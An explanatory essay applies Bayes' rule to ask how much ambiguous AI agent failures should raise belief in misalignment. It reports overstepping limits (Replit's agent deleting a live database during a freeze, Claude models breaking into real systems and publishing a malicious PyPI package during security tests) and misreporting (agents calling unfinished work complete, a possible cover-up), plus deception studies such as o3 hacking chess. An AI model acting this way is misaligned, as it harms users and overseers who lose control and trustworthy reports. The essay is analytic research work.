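# How much an ambiguous AI failure should change the belief that AI is misaligned

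## What makes an AI failure ambiguous, and how Bayes' rule weighs it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages on a user's behalf. Agents sometimes do things that their users have forbidden, or that cause serious damage. People who investigate such a failure want to know what went wrong, and often also whether the agent made an honest mistake or tends to act against the people it works for. AI safety researchers call that tendency misalignment. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to work out how much a failure should raise the probability of misalignment.

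A system is misaligned when its dispositions lead it to act against what its developers or users intend, for reasons other than lack of ability or information. Some writers define the word more broadly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, counts any divergence between behavior and intention, even when a model misunderstands the context and advises someone to walk to a car wash. Under that definition every failure is misalignment, so there is nothing left to infer. Under the narrower definition, a failure can have an innocent explanation, meaning an honest error caused by confusion, missing information, unclear instructions or a faulty environment. An ambiguous failure is a harmful or forbidden act that either misalignment or honest error could have caused.

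### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. Most of the public information about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

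Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and a file of standing instructions told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to SaaStr, he also gave eleven warnings in capital letters. On the misaligned reading, the agent understood the ban and overrode it because it got in the way of the work. On the innocent reading, the agent thought it was repairing an empty test database. At the time, Replit kept test data and live customer data in a single database, which Lemkin had not realized, and the agent issued its destructive commands after its queries came back empty. An agent that made this mistake might have done much the same. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for breaking the ban, because the instruction was clear, but agents do lose instructions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at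 Meta who told an email agent to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began to delete her messages in bulk.

After the deletion, the agent wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in, according to a passage quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* interprets the message as an attempted cover-up, which is a natural reading. The agent may instead have been honestly reporting what it found, because a language model knows about its earlier actions only if its current input records them. If the record of the command had dropped out of that input, the agent would have found an empty database and no sign of the cause. A full log of the session, including the agent's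 input when it wrote the message, would help to separate the two readings.

It is unclear why the agent falsely said that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin said the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known the options. Masad favored the second explanation, saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", as quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, but this would have helped the agent only if it had read the guide. Concealment fits the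 claim poorly, because an agent that wanted to hide the damage would be unlikely to announce that it was total and permanent.

Huang writes that the agent fabricated four thousand user records "to cover the damage". If it did, the innocent reading is hard to defend, because the agent would have had to know about the deletion and intend to hide it. The reports from 2025 do not establish that the agent invented the records after the deletion. TechTarget dates Lemkin's complaint about "fake data, fake reports" to the eighth day, before the deletion, and The Register lists the database of 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors. Data invented before the deletion cannot have been meant to hide it. Such data might still have served to hide bugs, as Lemkin alleged, but programmers also routinely fill unfinished applications with made-up entries, and language models readily produce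 plausible text where they lack facts.

Finally, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked, rated its conduct 95 out of 100 for severity. This confession is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, though it would be strong evidence from a human employee. Lemkin had asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, so his question already contained most of the answer. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, infers from the thread that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent on its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. A model that continues a conversation in the most plausible way will tend to apologize under such pressure, whatever caused the deletion.

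### Bayes' rule in odds form

Readings like these can go on for as long as anyone cares to argue. Bayes' rule replaces the question "which story fits?" with a comparison of two probabilities. Let M be the hypothesis that a system is misaligned, W the hypothesis that it is well-meaning, and E the failure. Write P(E|M) for the probability of the failure if the system is misaligned. The rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the failure has happened:

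P(M|E) = P(E|M) × P(M) / P(E)

P(W|E) = P(E|W) × P(W) / P(E)

Divide the first line by the second, and P(E), the overall probability of the failure, drops out. That is convenient, because P(E) is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. What remains is the odds form:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior is the probability someone assigns to misalignment before considering the failure, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Odds express a probability as a ratio, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio, P(E|M) / P(E|W), is the probability of the failure if the system is misaligned divided by its probability if the system is well-meaning.

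Suppose, for illustration, that a user starts with a 10% prior that the agent is misaligned, and that in a thousand sessions like Lemkin's a well-meaning agent would wipe the database ten times and a misaligned agent eleven times. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so the odds of misalignment go from 1:9 to 1.1:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9%. If instead the well-meaning agent would wipe the database once in a thousand sessions and the misaligned agent ten times, the ratio is 10, the odds become 10:9, and the probability rises to 10/19, or about 53%. Lemkin would have lost the same records in both cases. The formula uses only the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, so neither the size of the damage nor the rarity of the event matters by itself. Even a very rare failure leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely under both hypotheses.

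People often consider only one of the two probabilities in the ratio. Someone who says that a deletion followed by a false statement is what a misaligned AI would produce is talking about P(E|M), while the reply that a shared database explains everything is about P(E|W). Both can be right, but the ratio remains unknown until somebody says which probability is larger and by how much. An innocent explanation of one failure also doesn't rule out misalignment, because misaligned systems get confused and lack documentation too.

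The odds form also separates disagreement about the prior from disagreement about the likelihood ratio. A skeptic who starts at 1% and a worrier who starts at 10% can accept the same likelihood ratio of 10 and end up at about 9% and 53%. The failure has multiplied both their odds by 10, and they still differ because their priors did. If they disagree about the ratio, they have different ideas of how misaligned and well-meaning agents behave, which they can investigate. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, says that using the rule requires understanding each hypothesis well enough to imagine a world in which it is true and to predict from it. "The agent is misaligned" is not yet specific enough for that, because it covers both an agent that will break a rule to finish its assigned task and one with goals of its own,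 and the two would fail in different ways.

### Why the logarithms add

When there are several pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two failures with a ratio of 1.1 each give 1.21 together, provided that they are independent in a sense that needs some care. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the same rule also works by addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

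The British mathematician I. J. Good called the last term the weight of evidence. Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* quotes his definition, the logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. Good learned the method from Alan Turing in 1941, when both were breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park and had to judge between hypotheses from many small clues. Turing measured the weight in bans, where one ban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10, and in tenths of a ban, called decibans. Others use bits, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* does, where one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.

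The table starts from the same illustrative prior of 10%.

| Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 10.9% |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 18.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 52.6% |
| 100 | 20 | 91.7% |

Turing thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest difference in likelihood that a person could perceive. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Anyone who doesn’t agree must be a Marxist!* notes that his only evidence was the codebreakers' long experience, so this is a rule of thumb. If it is even roughly right, a failure with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is evidence too weak to perceive by intuition. It is reasonable to ignore one such failure, but someone who ignores every one will miss their combined weight, however many occur.

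The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence several times. We can add weights only if the observations are independent within each hypothesis. That is, whether we assume the system is misaligned or well-meaning, one failure must not make the next more or less likely. In the LessWrong essay's example, a sick patient who gets a false negative on a medical test will probably get another from the same kind of test, so the repeat carries less weight than the first result.

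If Goedecke is right that a model's later messages tend to continue in the direction of its earlier ones, and that one visible mistake makes another more likely, then the deletion, the false claim about recovery and the confession in the Replit session cannot count as three separate pieces of evidence. Even a well-meaning agent would be more likely to go wrong again in the same conversation after a first mistake. The fact that a dozen outlets reported the session doesn't make the evidence stronger either.

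### The puzzle

Most failures of AI agents resemble the Replit case in that somebody can offer a decent innocent account of them. Fortune (2026) reported another deletion of a live system, which went back to a setup mistake on a new laptop, and the user involved, Grigorev, spoke of "mistakes I made". When an AI coding tool at Amazon chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a thirteen-hour outage, Huang put the blame on the way people grant authority to such tools. The reasoning that follows from cases like these is short:

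1. An innocent explanation of a failure is nearly always available.
2. So the failure is about as likely from a well-meaning system as from a misaligned one, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.
3. So no single failure settles much.

An innocent explanation for a failure may be improbable, so having one isn't enough to put the likelihood ratio near 1. For example, an agent might easily lose track of one instruction, but it is less likely to lose track of eleven. The ratio is near 1 only if honest error would produce the failure almost as often as misalignment would, and someone has to estimate that for the failure in question. If the ratio is near 1, Bayes' rule implies that a single failure should barely change the belief that the AI is misaligned.

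Many failures could together be strong evidence even if each is weak. In theory, about 24 independent failures with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 weigh as much as one failure with a ratio of 10. It is unclear whether real failures are independent enough to add up this way, and whether their ratios are 1.1 rather than exactly 1. It is also unclear whether enough failures will accumulate in time. People can still catch and correct today's weaker systems when they fail, so they can keep collecting failures, as they did through the incidents of 2026. They might not be able to catch or correct a much stronger system. If the evidence became sufficient only after such a system was in use, it would come too late to inform the decision to build it.

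## Naming the rival explanations and scoring one failure

To score a failure with Bayes' rule, it helps to replace the question "misaligned or not" with three hypotheses. The first, honest error, is that the system is well-meaning and all its failures have innocent explanations. The second, task-bound misalignment, is that it is willing to break rules or cause harm to finish the assigned task but has no aim beyond that task. The third, goals beyond the task, is that it pursues its own aims across tasks, possibly in secret. All three describe the system rather than the single event, because any kind of system can misread an instruction.

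### Three hypotheses about one incident

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organizations during security tests. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software around the model). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed them to both an operational failure and two alignment issues. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic described these issues as biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence to justify continuing,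 and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the task.

The misconfiguration is present under all three hypotheses. It explains how an attack could reach real systems, but not how a well-meaning model would have behaved once the connection was open. The likelihood ratio therefore has to compare well-meaning and misaligned models in the same faulty environment.

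In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number, gave up, found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it. A model that will do almost anything to finish its task would often behave like this. A well-meaning model that mistook the internet for a simulation might too, but less often. A model with goals beyond the task has no special reason to work so hard for a flag in an exercise.

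The table turns this into numbers. All of them are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Failures of this kind per 1,000 runs | Probability after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 80% | 1 | 40% |
| Task-bound misalignment | 10% | 10 | 50% |
| Goals beyond the task | 10% | 2 | 10% |

Multiplying each prior by its failure rate gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing each product by their total, 2.0, gives the last column. The total probability of misalignment rises from 20% to 60%, entirely because task-bound misalignment becomes more likely. The probability of goals beyond the task does not change, because that hypothesis's failure rate, 2 per 1,000 runs, equals the average rate across the three hypotheses, weighted by their priors. If its rate were 1 per 1,000, the same as for honest error, the probability of goals beyond the task would fall to about 5%.

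Other kinds of behavior would raise the probability of misalignment. In the LessWrong discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI lab said that current systems do not subvert their training and audits, take strategic steps to cover up mistakes, or steer money toward causes they like in unrelated conversations. None of these would help a system with an ordinary assigned task, so a system with goals beyond that task would be much more likely to do them. Another participant objected that current systems probably lack the ability to subvert their training and audits. If so, the absence of subversion does little to lower the probability that they have such goals.

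Task-bound misalignment may also develop into secret aims over time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that systems that seek whatever gets them rewarded or selected have unstable motives. Such a system may start out unambitious and develop coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, for instance through context that its copies share. If so, a failure that is evidence only of task-bound misalignment still matters to someone mainly worried about secret aims, because task-bound misalignment makes those aims more likely to appear later.

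### The dispute over the word

People disagree about which failures count as misalignment. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians didn't. The essay calls the second drone misaligned. It extends the point to everyday faults in language models, arguing that they make things up because training rewarded confident guesses over admitting ignorance, and that they flatter because human raters preferred agreement.

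A reader of the essay asked why any departure from ideal behavior, including ordinary software bugs, would not then count as an alignment problem. The reader thought the concept was useful because it named a new kind of failure, in which the machine behaves as if it were hostile, and that most of the essay's examples did not fit this description.

Researchers tend to use "misalignment" broadly. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches ordinary conversations for signs that a model has done something wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, classifies fabrication under "Alignment", separately from errors of logic and tool use. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) places flattery on a boundary between social alignment and epistemic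 integrity.

The narrower definition of misalignment, which excludes failures caused by a lack of ability or information, resolves part of the reader's objection. A sorting program with a bug cannot sort correctly however the user phrases the request, so it lacks the ability and is not misaligned. The drone that shoots people in hats can aim well, and it counts as misaligned even though it is not hostile. Fabrication could count as misalignment or as a lack of information, depending on whether the model had some internal sign that it did not know the answer.

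Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude models that left large tasks unfinished and reported them as complete. When the user asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they immediately said no. This suggests that the information was available to them, though perhaps not prominent when they wrote the first report. The essay calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking", says it does not amount to coherent misaligned goals, and concedes that many of its examples could be capability problems. It adds that a human colleague who behaved this way would seem pathologically dishonest. One commenter replied that nobody says this of a hundred junior programmers who each make the same beginner's mistake once. The comparison has some force. A model usually starts a session with no memory of earlier corrections, so a repeated fault doesn't show that it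 ignored them.

Two other schemes try to sort failures more systematically, but neither quite matches the narrower definition. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores whether an agent broke a rule separately from whether its written reasoning showed that it understood the situation and justified the act. In one example, an email required staff to use a new system's web interface, but the agent ignored it and made the change through a programming interface. The judge found only partial reasoning. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rule-breaking came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. *AM-Bench* takes this as evidence that misalignment can occur without full awareness of the situation, but under the narrower definition, some of those cases may be honest errors.

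*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes errors that recur in one direction, which look like misalignment, from errors that vary between attempts, which resemble industrial accidents. But a well-meaning agent that always misreads a certain date format also fails consistently, and a misaligned agent that breaks a rule only when doing so looks safe may fail just once in a thousand attempts.

The definition of misalignment changes the likelihood ratio even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that in 10,000 runs, agents invent a test result ten times because of missing information, ten times from a trained habit of guessing, and once as knowing deception. Someone who doesn't count the habit as misalignment expects 20 invented results from an aligned system and 21 from a misaligned one, a ratio of 1.05. Someone who does count it expects 10 from an aligned system and 21 from a misaligned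 one, a ratio of 2.1. If both start out 10% confident that the system is misaligned, one invented result raises the first person's confidence to 10.4% and the second's to 18.9%.

### The ratio for one failure

Now compare honest error with misalignment of one specified kind. Let b be the innocent failure rate, which is how often, per run, a well-meaning system of the same ability would fail in this way. Then P(E|W) = b. A misaligned system of that ability makes the same honest errors at the same rate. Let s be the extra failure rate, the number of further visible failures per run that its misalignment adds. Then P(E|M) = b + s, and

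**likelihood ratio = (b + s) / b = 1 + s/b**

The likelihood ratio depends only on the rate of failures caused by misalignment (s) relative to the rate of honest errors (b). If, for illustration, b is 0.002, or two failures per thousand runs, and s is 0.0002, the likelihood ratio is 1.1 and a prior of 10% rises to 10.9%. If the developers make honest errors ten times rarer and s stays the same, b falls to 0.0002. The same failure then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the 10% prior to 18%. For a likelihood ratio of 10, misalignment would have to cause nine visible failures for every honest error.

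The formula also separates whether misalignment caused this failure from whether the system is misaligned, two questions that people tend to merge. With b at 0.002 and the same prior, the chance that misalignment caused this failure is only about 1%. Even in a system that is certainly misaligned, ten of every eleven such failures would be honest errors. If investigators could establish that an honest error caused this one, the event would be equally likely under both hypotheses, at rate b, and the ratio would return to 1. The probability of misalignment would then return to 10% but go no lower, because proving an honest error removes the evidence that the failure seemed to provide without adding evidence that the system is aligned.

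The ratio can also fall below 1 if misalignment prevents more visible failures than it adds. For example, an agent that wants to keep its access may quietly repair damage that a well-meaning agent should report. Suppose a misaligned agent hides half of its honest errors, which reduces the visible ones from 0.002 to 0.001 per run, and its misalignment adds 0.0002 visible failures per run. The total is then 0.0012 per run, the ratio is 0.6, and a visible failure lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 6%.

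A system needs some skill to hide its failures reliably, because it has to foresee what people will notice. Cruder concealment already occurs. Redwood Research describes an agent that ran a setup script, received error messages and reported that the job was done, though it acknowledged the failure when the user asked. Such an agent hides failures poorly, but it still reduces the number that people see.

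The value of s also varies by situation. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a deeply helpful AI and one with stranger drives would both act helpfully in the typical case, and that only edge cases can distinguish them. This means s is close to zero in ordinary work, so an ordinary failure has a ratio close to 1. The value of s would be larger where the task conflicts with a rule, or where a shortcut is open and nobody seems to be watching. One failure in those situations may be stronger evidence of misalignment than many failures in routine work, provided that honest errors are not equally common there. But honest errors are often more common there, because unusual situations also confuse well-meaning systems.

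### Errors in scoring a single case

Defenders of a system often stop once they have found an innocent explanation, without asking how probable it is. In the PyPI incident, the innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. The prompt had said there was no internet access, and security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a well-meaning model would have started with that belief. But the explanation also requires that the model kept the belief as contrary signs accumulated. Early in the run, the model wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted actors.

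Suppose, for illustration, that there were eight independent signs, and that a well-meaning model would explain away each one with probability 0.8, while a model bent on finishing the task would do so with probability 0.95. The well-meaning model would explain away all eight about 17% of the time and the other model about 66% of the time, a ratio of about 4 in favor of the second model. It is still possible that the model was well-meaning, but this explanation is much less probable after the eighth sign than after the first.

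Accusers make the reverse mistake when they reason that, because a well-meaning system would rarely fail like this, the system is probably not well-meaning. They confuse the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, discusses this error in cases of nurses and doctors suspected of murdering patients. In the earlier illustration, a well-meaning agent wiped the database only once in a thousand sessions, yet after the deletion there was still a 47% chance that the agent was well-meaning.

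Green and colleagues estimate that the prior odds of a given medical professional being a serial killer are on the order of one in millions. Even if a cluster of deaths is a million times more probable under murder than under coincidence, coincidence can therefore still be the more likely explanation. The same reasoning applies to AI systems, but with a different prior. Green and colleagues could compare a handful of proven killers with many millions of health workers, and nobody has a comparable count of misaligned and well-meaning models.

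If someone invents an explanation after the failure, its score should also reflect how likely its assumptions are. In the Replit case, test data and live data are known to have shared one database, so we can take that as given under both hypotheses. But it is an assumption that the agent had lost the instruction not to make changes. Suppose agents lose such an instruction in 5% of sessions and delete the database in 2% of those sessions. This explanation then contributes 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, to b. Someone who takes the loss for granted will use 0.02 instead, making this honest-error explanation look twenty times more probable than it should.

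The same objection applies to explanations that involve misalignment. Mythos 5 may have recognized that it was on the real internet and written the opposite in its chain of thought, but this assumes that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic looked for such a mismatch in the model's activations, the internal signals it computes as it works, and found only weak evidence of one.

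Late explanations can still be correct. Green and colleagues describe an English neonatal ward where deaths rose and suspicion fell on misconduct. A statistician then worked out the date of the rise, and a doctor recognized it as the date the ward had changed milk formula suppliers. That explanation was credible because it matched a specific date. In a Toronto case, investigators suspected a nurse for some time before anyone considered the new latex in the feeding tubes and bottles. An estimate of b should therefore allow for innocent causes that nobody has thought of yet.

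No hypothesis can be supported by every possible outcome, but a vague hypothesis of misalignment can seem to be. If an agent has deleted some files, a worried user might regard a confession as manipulation, a denial as deceit and silence as concealment. The probabilities of these three responses must add up to 1 under each hypothesis. If a denial is more likely under misalignment than under honest error, at least one of the other two responses must be less likely, and that response would be evidence against misalignment. A user whose belief in misalignment would rise from 10% to 18% whatever the agent did has learned nothing from its response.

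In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They discuss a study in which models played chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Weak players make unexpected moves too, so such moves don't distinguish cheating from bad play. The innocent explanation "it got confused somehow" is equally uninformative until somebody says what the agent misunderstood and what it would have done had it understood.

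Finally, people inflate the ratio when they search a long record for telling details and report only the ones they find. Green and colleagues recount the case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who was convicted of murder in 2003 and acquitted in 2010. Hospital officials had gone back through deaths and resuscitations on her shifts and picked out those that now looked suspicious, and investigators read a diary entry about "a very great secret" as sinister. An expert told the court that the chance of so many deaths on her shifts was 1 in 342 million, but Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as 1 in 25.

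The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which leaves a great deal of text to search. Suppose an investigator would find any of fifty phrases incriminating, and each independently appears in 1% of innocent transcripts and 5% of misaligned ones. If a transcript contains exactly one of them, that phrase alone has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of misalignment. But innocent transcripts contain an average of 0.5 of these phrases and misaligned ones 2.5, so finding only one fits innocence slightly better. Counting the 49 absent phrases lowers the ratio to about 0.66.

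Leaving out context has the same effect. Summerfield and colleagues cite the well-known story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and deceived the worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. When people retell it, they often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

### Where b and s could come from

Leaving b out amounts to assuming that an aligned model never fails, which sets b to zero and makes the ratio infinite for every failure. Summerfield and colleagues criticize many studies of scheming for showing only that models sometimes fall short of perfectly aligned behavior. They argue that perfect behavior is not an adequate null hypothesis, because randomness and odd inputs produce mistakes without any bad intent.

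A count of failures can't separate b from s. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six with unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. That frequency is an estimate of b if the models are well-meaning and of b + s if they are misaligned, so b has to be estimated from other evidence.

One possible way to estimate b is to consider how people would behave. Anthropic remarked that a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 went to, that this was no longer just an exercise, which suggests a low b. But b refers to a well-meaning system of the same ability, which would have weaknesses that people lack. For example, no human would have taken the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged.

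Another source is how the same model behaves with better information, since an honest error should become rarer once the model has the missing fact. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Much of that failure therefore seems to belong in b. Similar edits made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous, which points toward a larger s.

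To estimate s directly, researchers need a system they already know is misaligned, or at least one with a bad record. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Suppose an unfamiliar model does the same thing once. If Mythos 5 represents a misaligned system and the newer models represent a well-meaning one, the ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7, and a prior of 10% rises to 23%.

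The newer models may not be a fair standard of good intentions, since Anthropic calls their rate of harmful actions concerning. If nine-tenths of those actions came from a milder form of the same misalignment, which is only an illustrative guess, b would be 3%, the ratio about 27, and the probability 75%. There is also a case for leaving b at 30% or higher, because the newer models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

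Expert judgment is the remaining option where no such experiment exists. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used an AI model to score posts on X in which users showed AI systems apparently misbehaving. Their nine-point scale reserves scores of 5 and above for cases where an explanation related to scheming is more plausible than a mundane one. They told the model to assume mundane error when in doubt. To check the scale, they had two expert reviewers rate 52 posts. The reviewers' agreement was 0.70, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

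This shows that informed people can rank cases in a similar order, but not that they would agree on a likelihood ratio, because the scale also reflects how serious the behavior was and how credible the post was. The instruction to assume mundane error is a sensible way to keep false alarms out of a database, but it discards weak evidence, such as a failure with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would never reach a score of 5.

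Anthropic's judgment changed substantially within weeks. In July it relied heavily on what the models had written in their chains of thought, and it later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on that basis alone. Its description of what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident hardly changed, but it revised its estimate of how often a well-meaning model would have kept believing it was in a simulation, which is a judgment about b. Two careful people could disagree just as widely about the same transcript. For the simulated exercise, if their estimates of b differed tenfold, one could arrive at a probability of 23% and the other at 75%.

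## Counting the runs without failure and how the failure was found

The ratio 1 + s/b applies to a run in which something went wrong. Most runs end without a failure, and those are evidence too. Someone who updates on every failure and ignores every success will conclude that almost any system is misaligned if they watch it long enough.

### Why a clean run counts

Before a run, the probability that someone gives to misalignment must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

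P(M) = P(M|E) × P(E) + P(M|no E) × P(no E)

Writers on LessWrong call this law conservation of expected evidence. If a failure would raise the probability of misalignment, the absence of a failure must lower it. Otherwise, the average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, would be higher than the starting probability. The two changes can differ greatly in size. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* says that a low probability of strong evidence in one direction must balance a high probability of weak evidence in the other.

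In the earlier illustration, a well-meaning agent wipes the database once in a thousand sessions and a misaligned agent does so ten times. A deletion raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to 53%, while a session without one lowers it from 10% to about 9.9%. But a hundred such sessions lower it to about 4%, and roughly 250 cancel out one deletion.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has complained that some people apply only half of this rule, learning from the struggles of alignment but refusing to learn from the ways it has been easy so far. In 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and many observers became more worried about AI. Carlsmith thinks they should have become somewhat less worried again as later chatbots did nothing similar.

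How far beliefs should have moved back depends on how likely a repeat was. Chatbots have held an enormous number of conversations since Sydney, and users are quick to post the strange ones, so a general tendency to behave that way would very probably have come to light. The lack of such cases is good evidence against that tendency. It is much weaker evidence against a willingness to break rules during a long programming task, because a system has little opportunity to do that in ordinary conversation.

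In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the essayist Scott Alexander warns against the opposite error of changing a belief too much. He compares two theories about the war in Ukraine. Under the first, each new type of weapon that the United States sends carries a 2% chance that Putin will launch a tactical nuclear weapon. Under the second, the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries pass without a nuclear launch should lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%, since 0.98³ is about 0.94. If the chance under the first theory had been 90% per delivery, the same three deliveries would have lowered its probability from 50% to about 0.1%.

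Alexander also points out that some dangers grow over time. In his example, a patient takes 100, 250 and then 500 milligrams of an experimental drug without harm, ignoring the doctor's warning each time, and dies after taking 1,000. The doctor was right to be cautious at every dose, and Alexander thinks people who warned about successively larger AI models were right too. So we can't simply count runs without failure at one level of ability as evidence of safety at a higher one.

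### The ratio for a whole record

Suppose a system has completed n runs and failed in k of them, and that the runs are independent. Each failure multiplies the odds of misalignment by 1 + s/b. A clean run has probability 1 − b if the system is well-meaning and 1 − b − s if it is misaligned. When failures are rare, the ratio of these probabilities is very nearly 1 − s, so each clean run multiplies the odds by slightly less than 1. Over the whole record, the clean runs together contribute a factor of about e^(−sn), where e is the constant 2.718. This gives

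**likelihood ratio for k failures in n runs = (1 + s/b)^k × e^(−sn)**

Here n is the exposure, the number of runs in which the failure could have happened and would have been noticed.

The product sn is the expected number of extra failures from misalignment so far. In Alexander's example it is 3 × 0.02, or 0.06, and e^(−0.06) is again 0.94. If there have been no failures, b drops out of the formula and only sn matters. When sn reaches 3, a misaligned system is about one-twentieth as likely as a well-meaning one to have had no failures.

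Statisticians use the same arithmetic in the rule of three: if an event occurs zero times in n trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Cook (2011) calls absence of evidence "unusually strong evidence that something is at least rare", but not proof, and gives the example of the coelacanth, a fish that was caught after biologists had thought it long extinct.

The next table uses the illustrative rates from earlier, b = 0.002 and s = 0.0002, with 10,000 runs and a prior of 10%. A well-meaning system would fail 20 times on average and a misaligned one 22 times.

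| Failures in 10,000 runs | Ratio from the failures alone | Ratio with the clean runs included | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| 22 | 8.1 | 1.10 | 10.9% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 2.36 | 20.8% |

In 10,000 runs, 20 failures is exactly the number to expect from a well-meaning system. Multiplying the ratios for those failures and the 9,980 clean runs gives 0.91, which slightly lowers the probability of misalignment from 10%. Multiplying only the ratios for the failures would give 6.7 and raise the probability to 43%. With 21 failures, the probability would stay about the same. Counting clean runs also changes the earlier comparison, in which 24 failures with a ratio of 1.1 each weighed as much as one failure with a ratio of 10. If those 24 failures came from 10,000 runs, the combined ratio for all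 the runs is only about 1.3.

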